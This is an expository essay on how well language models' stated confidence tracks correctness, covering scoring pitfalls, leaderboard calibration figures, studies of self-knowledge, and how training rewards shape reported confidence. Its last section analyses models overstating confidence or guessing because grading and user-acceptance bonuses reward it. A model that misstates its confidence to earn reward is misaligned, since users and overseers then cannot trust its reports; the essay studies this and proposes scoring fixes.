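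Kim and Kang had five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answer questions from four datasets, giving 20 combinations of model and dataset. Each model wrote a short answer and stated its confidence as a probability. Kim and Kang then kept the answer, the stated confidence and the mark fixed, and looked up the answer's token probabilities twice, once after the bare question and once after the full prompt that had produced the answer.

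| | Token probabilities after the bare question | Token probabilities after the full prompt | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean AUROC | 0.568 | 0.757 | 0.702 |
| Mean ECE | 0.309 | 0.308 | 0.433 |

A researcher who used the bare question would conclude that stated confidence ranks answers better, but the full prompt would lead to the opposite conclusion. The method with the higher AUROC changed in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only cases where the difference was statistically clear with both prompts.

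The ECE figures were equal even though the mean token score rose from 0.149 after the bare question, where it was usually too low, to 0.732 after the full prompt, where it was always too high. This is probably because a chat model tends to start its reply to a bare question with a full sentence, so a two-word answer gets a low probability there even when the model can reliably answer the question. Consistent with this, most of the shift in AUROC appeared with the instruction to give only a short guess, before the prompt mentioned confidence. Because the scores differ so much, a rule to check every answer scoring below 0.5 would flag most answers after the bare question but few after the full prompt.

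Stated confidence also has weaknesses in these models. Kim and Kang had the models rate answers without telling them where the answers came from. On average, the models rated a correct answer only 0.056 higher than a plausible wrong one. They gave both answers the same rating in 46% of pairs and rated the wrong answer higher in 22%. On TriviaQA, replacing one accepted form of a correct answer with the standard form raised the rating by 0.114, about twice the average gap between correct and wrong answers. Models also rated their own wrong answers 0.044 higher than another model's wrong answers to the same question.

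Meyer and colleagues got far better results from second-call ratings, but they used stronger models, which rated only their own answers to easy questions. A user who asks a small model "how likely is this to be true?" about someone else's answer is closer to Kim and Kang's setup.

How well a confidence measure works can also change during a conversation. *Not One Belief* (2026) scored several measures on one transcript before and after a turn meant to persuade the model. Before the persuasion, direct confidence was barely better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.564, while the likelihood of the answer and P(True) were both near 0.85. Afterward, direct confidence rose to 0.729 and likelihood fell to 0.630. The stated confidence was about 0.3 lower than accuracy at both points, so a model can also be very underconfident.

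Even the order of the requests affects overconfidence. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) asked three older models, including GPT-4o, how confident they were about a question before asking separately for the answer. This significantly reduced overconfidence. When they told the models to answer as an expert or as a layman, stated confidence changed but accuracy stayed the same.

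Some changes to the prompt do little harm to stated confidence. *I-CALM* (2026) found that GPT-4o mini's stated confidence was about equally good on every reporting scale tested, including 0 to 1 and 0 to 20. In *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), stated confidence scored 0.986 for stability when the researchers reworded the request for an answer and 0.913 when they reworded the request for confidence. Models with 32 billion parameters or fewer were less stable.

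A model's stated confidence is sometimes inconsistent even when the prompt stays the same. According to *Read Your Own Mind* (2025), a model may give answer A with 100% confidence and then, asked the same question again, answer B with 95%. The probabilities of two competing answers can't total more than 100%, so at least one of these numbers is far too high, but a user who asks only once will not notice.

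### Choices in the scoring

Researchers can also create or hide overconfidence when they score the replies. Karmakar and Chatterjee's program took the first character of each reply as the answer to a multiple-choice question. When a prompt told the models to reason first, replies began with words such as "The" or "Let", and measured accuracy on a science test fell from about 80% to 14%. Searching the same replies for the final answer recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. Without that check, a study of confidence would have reported enormous overconfidence caused by the marking program.

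Researchers can make a similar mistake with token probabilities. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.06 to the letter A, 0.04 to the other three letters together, and 0.90 to words such as "The". Its confidence in A is 0.06 if the researcher uses the raw probability and 0.06 / 0.10 = 0.6 if she counts only the four letters. Papers report ECE from both versions under the same name. Across 125 combinations of model, test and prompt, switching versions changed ECE by 0.149 on average. The largest change was a fall from 0.891 to 0.066.

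A model does not always give a number when asked for its confidence. With one wording of the prompt, Mistral 7B gave a readable confidence in only 0.2% of its replies on a test of film-review sentiment. It usually did much better with other wordings. If researchers drop the unreadable replies and average over the wordings, their results won't show this failure.

Round numbers also make stated confidence harder to score. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found that Qwen3-32B gave only eight different confidence values on one test, and more than half of its ratings were exactly 95. With so many ties, a ranking measure needs a rule for drawing the curve between the few distinct values. When the researchers changed that rule from steps to straight lines, estimating confidence from agreement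 among samples fell from the best method to the worst.

### Humanity's Last Exam and the newest models

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions written by nearly 1,000 experts. Its public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, gives a calibration error next to accuracy for most models. Each model states an answer and a confidence, and another model, o3-mini, compares the answer with the key. The calibration error is a root-mean-square version of ECE:

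$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,(\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b))^2}$$

Squaring gives large gaps more weight. If half the answers fall in a band with no gap and half in a band with a 40-point gap, the ECE is 20 points and the RMS error is about 28. The RMS error is never smaller than the ECE for the same bands, so the leaderboard's figures are not directly comparable with the ECEs of other studies.

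The table shows how the figures have changed. The first row comes from the August 2025 version of Scale AI's leaderboard, *Humanity's Last Exam*. The figures for the named models come from an encyclopedia article of the same title, which took them from the leaderboard in February 2026. The last column is the error a model would have had if it had stated 100% confidence in every answer, which equals its error rate.

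| Entry | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Error from always stating 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate model, August 2025 | 25.3 | 50 | 74.7 |
| Kimi K2.5, February 2026 | 24.4 | 67 | 75.6 |
| GPT-5 Pro, February 2026 | 31.6 | 49 | 68.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 34.4 | 46 | 65.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, February 2026 | 45.9 | 50 | 54.1 |
| Most accurate model, November 2026 | 54.8 | 39 | 45.2 |
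| Second, November 2026 | 46.5 | 20 | 53.5 |
| Third, November 2026 | 46.4 | 51 | 53.6 |

Between August 2025 and November 2026, the leading model's calibration error fell from 50 to 39. The drop seems to come from better answers rather than better judgment about them, since a model that gets more answers right has less room to be overconfident. Always stating 100% confidence would have given the 2025 leader a much higher error, but would have added only 6 points to the 2026 leader's.

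The second and third models in November got almost the same share of questions right, but one had a calibration error of 20 and the other had an error of 51, which is about as bad as claiming certainty every time. So overconfidence on very hard questions is not inevitable at this level of ability.

The exam probably overstates how overconfident models are in ordinary use, because it included a question only if several leading models of the time got it wrong. A perfectly calibrated model that states 90% confidence on each of 1,000 questions will get about 100 wrong. If an examiner builds a test from those 100, the model will score zero on it while still stating 90% confidence. Newer models weren't used to select the questions, but they are likely to share some of the older models' mistakes.

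Wrong answer keys shift the results in the same direction. According to the encyclopedia article, an outside investigation in 2025 suggested that about 30% of the keys for the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the exam's team partly replicated this finding. In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety, which created the exam with Scale AI, released a version cleaned up over the previous year.

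Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has sections on factual hallucination and honesty, but its table of contents lists none on the calibration of stated confidence. It does describe how often the model declines to answer, which is a crude self-report with only two values. On factual questions without access to sources, Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. The exam's leaderboard lists an accuracy of 46.1% for the recent Claude Sonnet 5.5 but no calibration error.

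The clearest figures for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are still the AUROCs of just under 0.8 from the satellite-image test. These are similar to the result of the broad MMLU comparison and well below the trivia result.

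## Whether a model knows more about its errors than an outsider does

A model's stated confidence can help separate its right answers from its wrong ones, but an outsider may be able to do that just as well. People can often guess which questions a model will get wrong by reading them, since obscure questions are harder than familiar ones for almost everyone.

Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of France and the winner of the 2010 Rosenblatt award, and the model states 99% confidence in the first answer and 70% in the second. The user could have guessed that the model would be less sure of the second, because the capital of France is in every atlas and the award winner is in a few lists of engineering prizes. But the user cannot see whether this particular model learned the winner's name in training. If the model has some sign of whether it did, and that sign affects its stated confidence,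 then the stated confidence reflects *privileged knowledge*, meaning information about a model's own correctness that no outside observer can recover.

If a model has information about its errors that an outsider lacks, discarding its self-report would waste evidence, much as Pechan thought that ignoring the collector wasted what only the collector knew. Without such information, an outsider could supply an equally good confidence estimate, and users would have little reason to ask the model for one.

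### Confidence and the decision to commit

A model's stated confidence might reflect how likely the answer is to be right or how ready the model is to stand by it. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, designed an experiment to tell these apart. It has two stages:

1. The model answers a question. In a separate step it rates its confidence in that answer, either by choosing one of ten labeled classes or by giving a number from 0 to 100. The prompt does not mention any later decision.
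2. The model sees its answer again and chooses whether to commit or abstain. If it commits, an imaginary user receives the answer. If it abstains, the user receives "I don't know".

Kumaran also computed token-probability confidence from the probabilities that the model gave to the answer options in the first stage, after using a separate set of questions to adjust them to match accuracy better. Many of the questions, including the one about Rosenblatt, came from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that Kumaran turned into multiple choice. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) print the Rosenblatt question as their example in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, with Linus Pauling, Sugeno, Kazuo Tanaka and "Golden Gate" as the options.

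For each kind of confidence, Kumaran calculated two AUROCs on the same answers. One measures how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and the other how well it separates answers the model later committed to from answers it withheld. An invented case with four answers shows how far apart the two can be:

| Answer | Right? | Later decision | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
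| 1 | Yes | Commit | 0.9 |
| 2 | No | Commit | 0.9 |
| 3 | Yes | Abstain | 0.5 |
| 4 | No | Abstain | 0.5 |

Stated confidence predicts the decision perfectly here (AUROC 1) but predicts correctness no better than chance (AUROC 0.5).

The real gaps were smaller. Kumaran tested Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B on both SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro, for eight combinations of model and test. The models answered without reasoning first.

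| Kind of confidence | AUROC for correctness | Median gap (commitment minus correctness) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated, ten classes | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.13 |
| Stated, 0 to 100 | 0.51 to 0.68 | +0.20 |
| Token-probability | 0.62 to 0.80 | +0.02 |

The median for the 0-to-100 scale leaves out Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro, because the model gave a confidence of 100 in over 98% of cases. In the other combinations of model and benchmark, stated confidence usually predicted what the model would do much better than it predicted whether the model was right. Token-probability confidence predicted both about equally well.

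A gap like this can arise even if the rating reflects only the chance of being right. For example, if a perfectly calibrated model commits to every answer it rates above 0.7 and no others, its confidence predicts commitment with an AUROC of 1. It cannot predict correctness that well, because one in ten of the answers it rates at 0.9 is wrong.

Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token-probability confidence could account for and tested the remainder. For example, if answers with a token-probability confidence of 0.6 usually get a stated confidence of 0.7, an answer that gets 0.85 has a remainder of +0.15. If the model had used extra evidence about correctness in its rating, answers with a positive remainder should be right more often than answers with a negative one.

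When Kumaran removed token-probability confidence from the class ratings, the remainder predicted correctness with a median AUROC of 0.49, no better than guessing, but it predicted commitment with a median of 0.64. When Kumaran instead removed stated confidence from token-probability confidence, the remainder predicted correctness at 0.69 and commitment at 0.63.

Kumaran concludes that stated confidence contains a separate signal of readiness to commit. The analysis doesn't quite establish this, since the rating and the later decision could share some random variation if the model draws both from the same internal state. The 0.49 matters more for anyone deciding whether to use stated confidence, because a person who already had these models' token probabilities would have learned almost nothing more about correctness from it.

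This does not hold for models that reason before answering. Four of them, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2, had a median gap of +0.16 across four question sets, one of which was Humanity's Last Exam. But their token probabilities were a poor alternative. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better in four of the seven cases where Kumaran could compare the two measures.

In every combination of model and test, the models withheld wrong answers more often than right ones, by 3 to 26 percentage points. A signal of commitment therefore carries some information about correctness, but less than a user would assume from a number labeled "confidence".

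### A better result on trivia

Gemma 3 27B, one of the same models, did much better in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026). It answered 75.5% of 7,227 TriviaQA questions correctly. Its stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.74, almost as good as the 0.76 from token probabilities, and was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.13 against 0.20 for token probabilities.

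The difference in the questions probably explains most of this. The SimpleQA version was multiple choice, which allows lucky guesses, and some of its wrong options were deliberately similar to the right one. The two results are also compatible, because Kumaran's claim about commitment is comparative. A confidence score can predict correctness fairly well and the model's behavior even better.

The trivia study also asked Gemma to look at each answer again and say whether it was correct. It endorsed 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, this would give roughly the following:

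| | Model endorses its answer | Model rejects its answer |
|---|---|---|
| 755 right answers | 740 | 15 |
| 245 wrong answers | 167 | 78 |

About 84% of the rejected answers would be wrong, so a rejection is strong evidence of an error. An endorsement is much weaker evidence that an answer is right, since 18% of the endorsed answers would be wrong, compared with 24.5% of all answers.

So self-reports can certainly be informative. None of these figures shows whether another judge could have done as well.

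### Letting another model judge

A model with privileged knowledge of its own errors should predict its own correctness better than a similar model can. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Generalized Correctness Models*. They collected answers to MMLU questions from Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, two models of similar size, and marked them right or wrong. They then trained each model to predict its own correctness and, separately, the other model's, using roughly 10,000 marked examples each time. In one version the predicting model saw the question and the answer, and in the other it saw only the question.

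| Model being judged | Judge | AUROC, answer hidden | AUROC, answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.784 |

With the answers shown, Qwen judged Llama's answers far better than Llama did, probably because Qwen has more subject knowledge. It gets 83.5% of MMLU questions right, compared with Llama's 78.3%, so it can identify wrong answers more often.

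Hiding the answers removes most of that benefit. Qwen's lead over Llama as a judge was then 0.031 when judging Qwen and 0.006 when judging Llama, which would fit a small advantage for self-judgment. But with the answers shown, Qwen's lead was smaller when judging Qwen (0.054) than when judging Llama (0.087), and tests with other models found no consistent advantage for self-judgment. Training the judges made no difference to this result. In one untrained pair, Llama3.1-8B was better than Qwen2.5-7B at judging both models.

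A record of past answers helped more in predicting a model's correctness than being the same model did. Xiao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on marked answers from eight models and called the result a Generalized Correctness Model. It predicted the correctness of Llama3-70B, a model almost nine times its size, with an AUROC of 0.849, compared with 0.584 for Llama's own P(True) score. This comparison favors the small model because Llama had no training on marked answers. In a fairer comparison, the general model predicted Qwen3-8B's correctness with an AUROC of 0.867, against 0.835 for a copy of Qwen3-8B trained only on its own record.

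The general model even worked for Phi-3-mini, whose answers it had never seen. Its AUROC was 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a judge trained only on Phi-3-mini's answers. It had more trouble with a change of subject. After training on MMLU alone, it ranked TriviaQA answers well (AUROC 0.896), but its ECE rose to 0.105.

This fits the Army's practice of basing the letter grade on previous reporting, although an officer would not expect the records of fifty other informants to be a better guide to an informant than his own record. Other models' records are a better guide here because language models tend to fail on the same questions, while human informants, who have different lives and contacts, presumably do not.

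### Twenty models and one scale of difficulty

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested what models say about themselves rather than what researchers can train them to predict. They use *individuated metacognition* to mean a model's ability to assess its own abilities question by question, in a way specific to that model and without working out the answer. They tested 20 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six sets of questions covering facts, law, mathematics and scientific code.

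Each model said whether it could answer a question before it tried. On the factual set SQuAD, for example, the researchers removed the passage that normally comes with each question and asked the model whether it could answer without it. They then compared the models in pairs. If each model is reporting on itself, and Claude says yes to a question while Gemini says no, Claude should do better on that question. They measured this relation with Kendall's tau, which is 0 for no relation and 1 for a perfect one.

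The average tau was 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on olympiad mathematics and 0.072 on MATH, an easier mathematics set. Claude's self-assessments matched Gemini's performance about as well as they matched Claude's own.

Even these small values need not reflect self-knowledge. A strong model that always answers yes will usually do better than a weak model that always answers no. The difference in their replies then predicts the difference in their results, although neither model has assessed any of the questions. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, the relation disappeared on every set except MATH.

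The exception arose because reasoning models, when asked whether they could solve a problem, often solved it first and then replied. The effect came from pairs in which only one model reasoned (median tau of 0.129) and was not statistically significant in the other pairs. An outsider can solve the problem too, so this is not privileged knowledge. A confidence rating based on a solved problem is still useful, and a user may not care how the model arrived at it.

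On factual questions, the models mostly shared one scale of difficulty and differed in how hard a question had to be before they said no. This suggests that pooling their replies should work well. To test this, the researchers asked one or two models on each question set to assess themselves 20 times, then compared each model's share of yes replies with the average of single replies from all the models. The average was the better predictor in six of seven cases and about equal in the seventh. On SQuAD, Claude 3 Haiku's own judgment had an AUROC of 0.622, compared with 0.750 for the average. GPT-4o came closer, with 0.731 compared with 0.751.

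Yes-or-no replies are a crude measure, because a model will reply yes whether it estimates its chance of being right at 55% or 95%. The models also gave these replies before answering the questions. A rating given with a finished answer, such as "95% sure", might contain more information, and the results on easy trivia in the previous section suggest that it sometimes does. So the study is strong evidence against models having privileged knowledge of whether they will answer a question correctly, but weaker evidence about their ratings of finished answers.

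### Questions on which models disagree

Models tend to find the same questions hard, which creates a problem for all such comparisons. On SQuAD, the models as a group largely answered the questions they expected to answer, with a correlation of 0.591. When Moran and Whiting dropped the questions on which nearly all models had the same result or the same self-assessment, the correlation fell to 0.230.

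*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) argues that agreement between models can hide privileged knowledge. Suppose two models answer 1,000 factual questions and both succeed or both fail on 800 of them. One model, acting as the outsider, could predict the other's results correctly 80% of the time from its own results alone. Even if the other model had excellent private information about itself, it could beat the outsider only on the remaining 200 questions, and the difference might be too small to see in an average over all 1,000.

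The researchers looked for such information in *hidden states*, the long lists of numbers that a model computes as it reads a text and before it writes a reply. A *probe* is a simple classifier that takes these numbers as input. They trained one probe on the hidden states of the model that would answer the questions, and other probes on the hidden states of different models reading the same questions. Every probe had to predict whether the first model would be right. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on three factual question sets and two sets of mathematics problems.

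On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states gave no reliable advantage over another model's in predicting its errors. The models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems, so the argument predicts this result whether or not privileged knowledge exists.

Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. They did not retrain the probes, because a retrained probe could have learned to detect signs that the outsider would succeed and predict the opposite. On the factual questions, probes on the model's own hidden states now did better than the outside probes in all nine combinations of model and question set. In mathematics they still had no advantage, and the outside probes were often better on one of the two sets.

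The paper reports a factual advantage of about 5%, meaning that the model's own hidden states closed about 5% of the distance to a perfect score. In a later run that added a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, the statistically significant gains in AUROC were between 0.015 and 0.034, averaged over layers. The published figures imply that the probes on a model's own hidden states had AUROCs of about 0.49 to 0.57 on the disputed questions, so some were no better than guessing. Using the best layer instead of the average gave larger gains, up to 0.081.

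Part of the gap may also come from the researchers' choice of questions where exactly one of the two models is right. If the outsider's hidden states contain signs that the outsider will succeed, those signs mislead the outside probe, because on these questions the other model fails whenever the outsider succeeds. A gap would still mean that the models have some privileged knowledge, but the size of the gap depends partly on how badly the probe is misled. The finding is therefore best not read as evidence that they have much of it.

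The difference between facts and mathematics makes sense because anyone can see that a long calculation is hard by reading it, but a question gives little sign of whether a model can recall Michio Sugeno's name, which depends on what it happened to retain from training. Consistent with this, the factual advantage was near zero in the network's early layers and became reliable a quarter to two fifths of the way through, where earlier research suggests that models retrieve facts.

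### What a model contains and what it says

In the two studies of disagreement, Ashuach and colleagues found a small amount of privileged knowledge about facts in models' hidden states, while Moran and Whiting found none in models' replies. Both findings can be correct, because a model can contain information about its own errors that does not affect what it says about them.

*Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026), a philosophical paper on agents that act against their own assessment of the evidence, draws a general distinction between all the information a system contains and the part that shapes its judgments about whether its conclusions are justified. On this view, the model contains private information about facts, but little or none of it affects its yes-or-no judgments. This explanation is plausible but not demonstrated, because the studies used mostly different models.

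Several experiments have measured how much information is lost between a model's internal states and its stated confidence. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) compared stated confidence with a probe on the same reasoning, and the probe did better on every measure. On SimpleQA, one Qwen model's stated confidence was far too high, with an ECE of 0.661. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that probes beat stated confidence in all three subject areas it tested, and that the signal was easier to read after the model had worked out its solution.

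In the trivia study by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma changed some of its wrong answers when it got a second try, and some of the new answers were right. Stated confidence and token probabilities together could not predict which errors it would correct (AUROC 0.475), but the hidden state just after the first answer weakly predicted this (0.614). So the model had some information about whether it could correct an error, but its stated confidence and token probabilities did not reflect it.

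A model's written reasoning can contain signs of doubt that are missing from its final judgment, and anyone with the text can read them. Moran and Whiting built a simple classifier that counted features of the model's reasoning about its own ability, including words such as "maybe" and "stuck". On law, MMLU and MATH questions, the classifier predicted correctness better than the model's own repeated yes-or-no judgment. For GPT-4o on MMLU, the classifier's AUROC was 0.706, compared with 0.632 for the repeated judgment.

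Much of what a probe finds is the ordinary difficulty of the question, so not all of it counts as privileged knowledge. When Ashuach and colleagues cut the questions down to their names and nouns, probes kept about three quarters of their gain over guessing on two of the factual sets. An outsider can read names and nouns as easily as the model can. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) similarly reports that on several tests of self-knowledge, a probe given only the numbers encoding the input's words, before the model had processed them, did as well as the model itself.

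*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) shows one way to control for question difficulty. Early in a model's reasoning, hidden states added little to what difficulty and other simple measures already predicted. But they could still help distinguish a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question, which difficulty cannot explain. This does not establish whether a second model could have done the same by reading the two attempts.

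In the commitment experiment, by contrast, the hidden states contained less information about correctness than about the model's coming decision. Kumaran probed Gemma 4 just after it answered and before it was told that it would have to commit or abstain. The probe predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, but correctness with only 0.66. The three confidence measures together predicted correctness about as well. So better access to a model's internals does not always produce a much better estimate of whether it is right.

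Someone who sees only a model's text would probably lose very little by ignoring its self-report if they also had an equally capable second model and a record of marked answers. If they had neither, they would lose their only guide, which is often a decent one. The small private signal about facts does not change this much, since users of commercial models can't read hidden states.

### Larger models

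Ashuach and colleagues worked mainly with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. They also checked Qwen-3-32B and found a similar result on two of the three factual datasets, but no clear advantage on the third. A larger model might have more privileged knowledge because it represents its own memory better, or less if larger models increasingly know the same facts.

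The most relevant test of newer models concerns their behavior in general. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) showed models including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro the actual questions from nine evaluations, then asked them to predict how they would behave, such as how often they would abandon a right answer when a user objected. The models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.24 with their real behavior. The average of the other models' predictions about themselves was a better guide to a given model's behavior, with a correlation of 0.35. The largest models showed no detectable improvement in self-knowledge over the smaller ones, although the uncertainty was too wide to rule out a small improvement.

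One of the nine evaluations measured accuracy by subject, which is close to the kind of record an officer would want. A model's results had a correlation of 0.43 with its own forecast of where it would do well, 0.62 with the other models' forecasts about themselves, and 0.83 with the other models' actual accuracy. Only about 4% of the predictable variation was specific to the individual model, so there was little private knowledge for a model to have. The models also forecast higher scores for themselves than for "capable AI agents in general".

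Some research does find an advantage for self-prediction. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a dispute over one such result. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behavior in hypothetical situations, and these models did better than other models trained to predict the same behavior. Song and colleagues replied that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and a model is most similar to itself. On their account, the advantage is real but doesn't come from access only the model has, because a near-copy would have done almost as well.

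More recent attempts have mostly failed to find that a model has an advantage over outsiders. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers, but neither predicted its own behavior better than the other model did after the same training. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to state how accurate it was on different kinds of image. Its statements reflected weaknesses specific to it, but an older Qwen model that read the same answers did about as well.

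These results concern rates over many questions or the effects of a changed prompt, not whether a particular answer is right. A leading model's "95% sure" about Hinton could still contain information that no other model could supply. To test this, researchers would have to compare the leading model's stated confidence with another model's rating of the same answers, on factual questions that only one of the two models gets right.

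## How training and rewards change the confidence a model states

Training can slant a model's reports, much as an interest in being believed can slant a human source's. In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces many answers, a *grader* (a program, a person or another model) gives each one a score, called the *reward*, and training makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. If the reward depends on the confidence the model states, training will change that stated confidence even if the model has learned nothing new about its own errors.

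### A bonus for high confidence

Because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, a model trained on it minimizes its expected loss by stating its best estimate of the probability. If that estimate is 0.6, the expected loss is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24 when the model states 0.6, and 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.8² = 0.28 when it states 0.8, so the overstatement adds 0.04 to the expected loss.

Now suppose users accept any answer stated at 0.8 or above without checking it, and the developer, who wants satisfied users, subtracts a bonus from the loss for each accepted answer. Stating 0.6 still gives an expected loss of 0.24, while stating 0.8 gives 0.28 minus the bonus, so overstating confidence lowers the expected loss whenever the bonus exceeds 0.04.

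The penalty for overstating is smallest just below the threshold. Raising an estimate of $q$ to 0.8 carries a penalty of $(0.8-q)^2$, which is 0.09 for an estimate of 0.5 but only 0.01 for 0.7. With a bonus of 0.05, the best policy is to raise every estimate between about 0.58 and 0.8 to 0.8. If a model gives 100 answers with a 0.6 chance of being right, 100 with a 0.7 chance and 100 with a 0.8 chance, it will state 0.8 for all 300, and about 210 will be right. A reader who keeps a record will learn that answers this model rates at 0.8 are right about 70% of the time, but she can't tell from the record which ones had only a 0.6 chance. Using stated confidence as a credential can therefore erase the differences between estimates that made it useful.

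A threshold has this effect only through feedback. If an office applies the 0.8 rule to a model that has finished training, the confidence it states doesn't change. The effect begins when the developer trains the next version on records of which answers users accepted, or when buyers choose whichever model needs the least checking.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Many graders ignore confidence and give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know." Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that under this rule a model should never decline to answer, because even a wild guess has some chance of earning the point. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew, and got three different dates, all wrong. A random date would be right about once in 365 tries,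 so guessing would still score higher on average than "I don't know."

Their remedy is a penalty for wrong answers, which the question itself announces. The model should answer only if it is more than $t$ confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. With a chance $q$ of being right, the expected score for answering is

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

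which is above zero exactly when $q$ is above $t$. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. (The paper prints 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.)

If two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions, one might decline the remaining 30 while the other guesses and gets 6 of them right. Right-or-wrong grading gives the guesser 76 points and the other model 70. Grading with a threshold of 0.75 deducts 3 points for each of the guesser's 24 wrong answers, which lowers its score to 4 and leaves the other model's at 70.

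Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests of language models. Nine of them, including Humanity's Last Exam and the programming test SWE-bench, graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give some credit, but might still score "I don't know" below an answer with invented facts. They argue that adding a few special tests of honesty won't help much while the tests that developers compete on reward guessing. Their review shows which behavior the scoring favors, but not how much of any real model's overconfidence comes from it.

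Some developers already penalize wrong answers. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports right answers minus wrong ones on a factual test called AA-Omniscience. This is a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5. Opus 5 scored higher than the older Opus 4.8, with 11% more right answers and 6% more wrong ones. If those are percentage points, Opus 5 leads by 5 points but would trail by 7 with a penalty of 3, so which model looks better depends on how much a wrong answer harms the user.

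The same penalty can fix the acceptance bonus. Suppose the developer adds a bonus $b$ for each accepted answer that is right and subtracts $4b$ for each accepted answer that is wrong, since $0.8/(1-0.8) = 4$. Overstating confidence in an answer with a 0.6 chance of being right then changes the expected reward by $0.6b - 0.4 \times 4b = -b$, on top of the Brier loss, so the model again does better by being honest. But someone has to find the errors, and users accept answers so that they don't have to check them. If half the wrong answers go unnoticed and count as right, an answer with a 0.7 chance of being right will count as right 85% of the time, and the model will again gain by stating 0.8 or more.

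Human raters also push models toward confident answers. Developers often have people compare answers and then train a *reward model* to predict which answer people will prefer. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the reward model learns this preference. It then rewards confident wording directly, much like the bonus above, so an invented answer can score higher than an admission of ignorance.

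### Misstatement and uncorrected error

A model's stated confidence can be too high for different reasons. In a *misstatement*, the model has better information about its answer but reports something else because doing so has been rewarded. The clearest cases are those where the model's own reasoning shows that it has the better information. In an *uncorrected error*, nobody ever scored the stated confidence, so training never brought it into line with the facts. Feedback on accuracy should fix an uncorrected error, but a misstatement may return wherever overstating earns the model more reward.

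Reward can also make a model overstate its confidence out of habit, because training strengthens whatever scored well, whether or not the model represents the grader. A high calibration error alone therefore doesn't show that a model is being dishonest. Researchers can get better evidence by changing what the model expects to be rewarded for while keeping the facts fixed, or by comparing its reports with its private reasoning.

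### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested whether feedback on the number works. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to reason, answer and then state a confidence $q$. The reward was

$$R = \text{correct} - (q - \text{correct})^2,$$

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 0.9 earns 0.99 and a wrong one at 0.9 earns −0.81.

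Under this reward, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting its chance honestly. An answer with a chance $p$ of being right, honestly reported, earns $p - p(1-p) = p^2$ on average, so a chance of 0.6 earns 0.36, and the average rises with $p$. Giving an answer the model knows is wrong and stating zero confidence in it is also perfectly calibrated, but it earns 0, which is less than the average for an honestly reported answer with any chance of being right.

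Not every proper scoring rule works here. If the penalty were logarithmic instead of squared, a model that honestly stated 0.6 confidence would score about 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average. It would do better to give an answer that is certainly wrong and state zero confidence, which would score 0.

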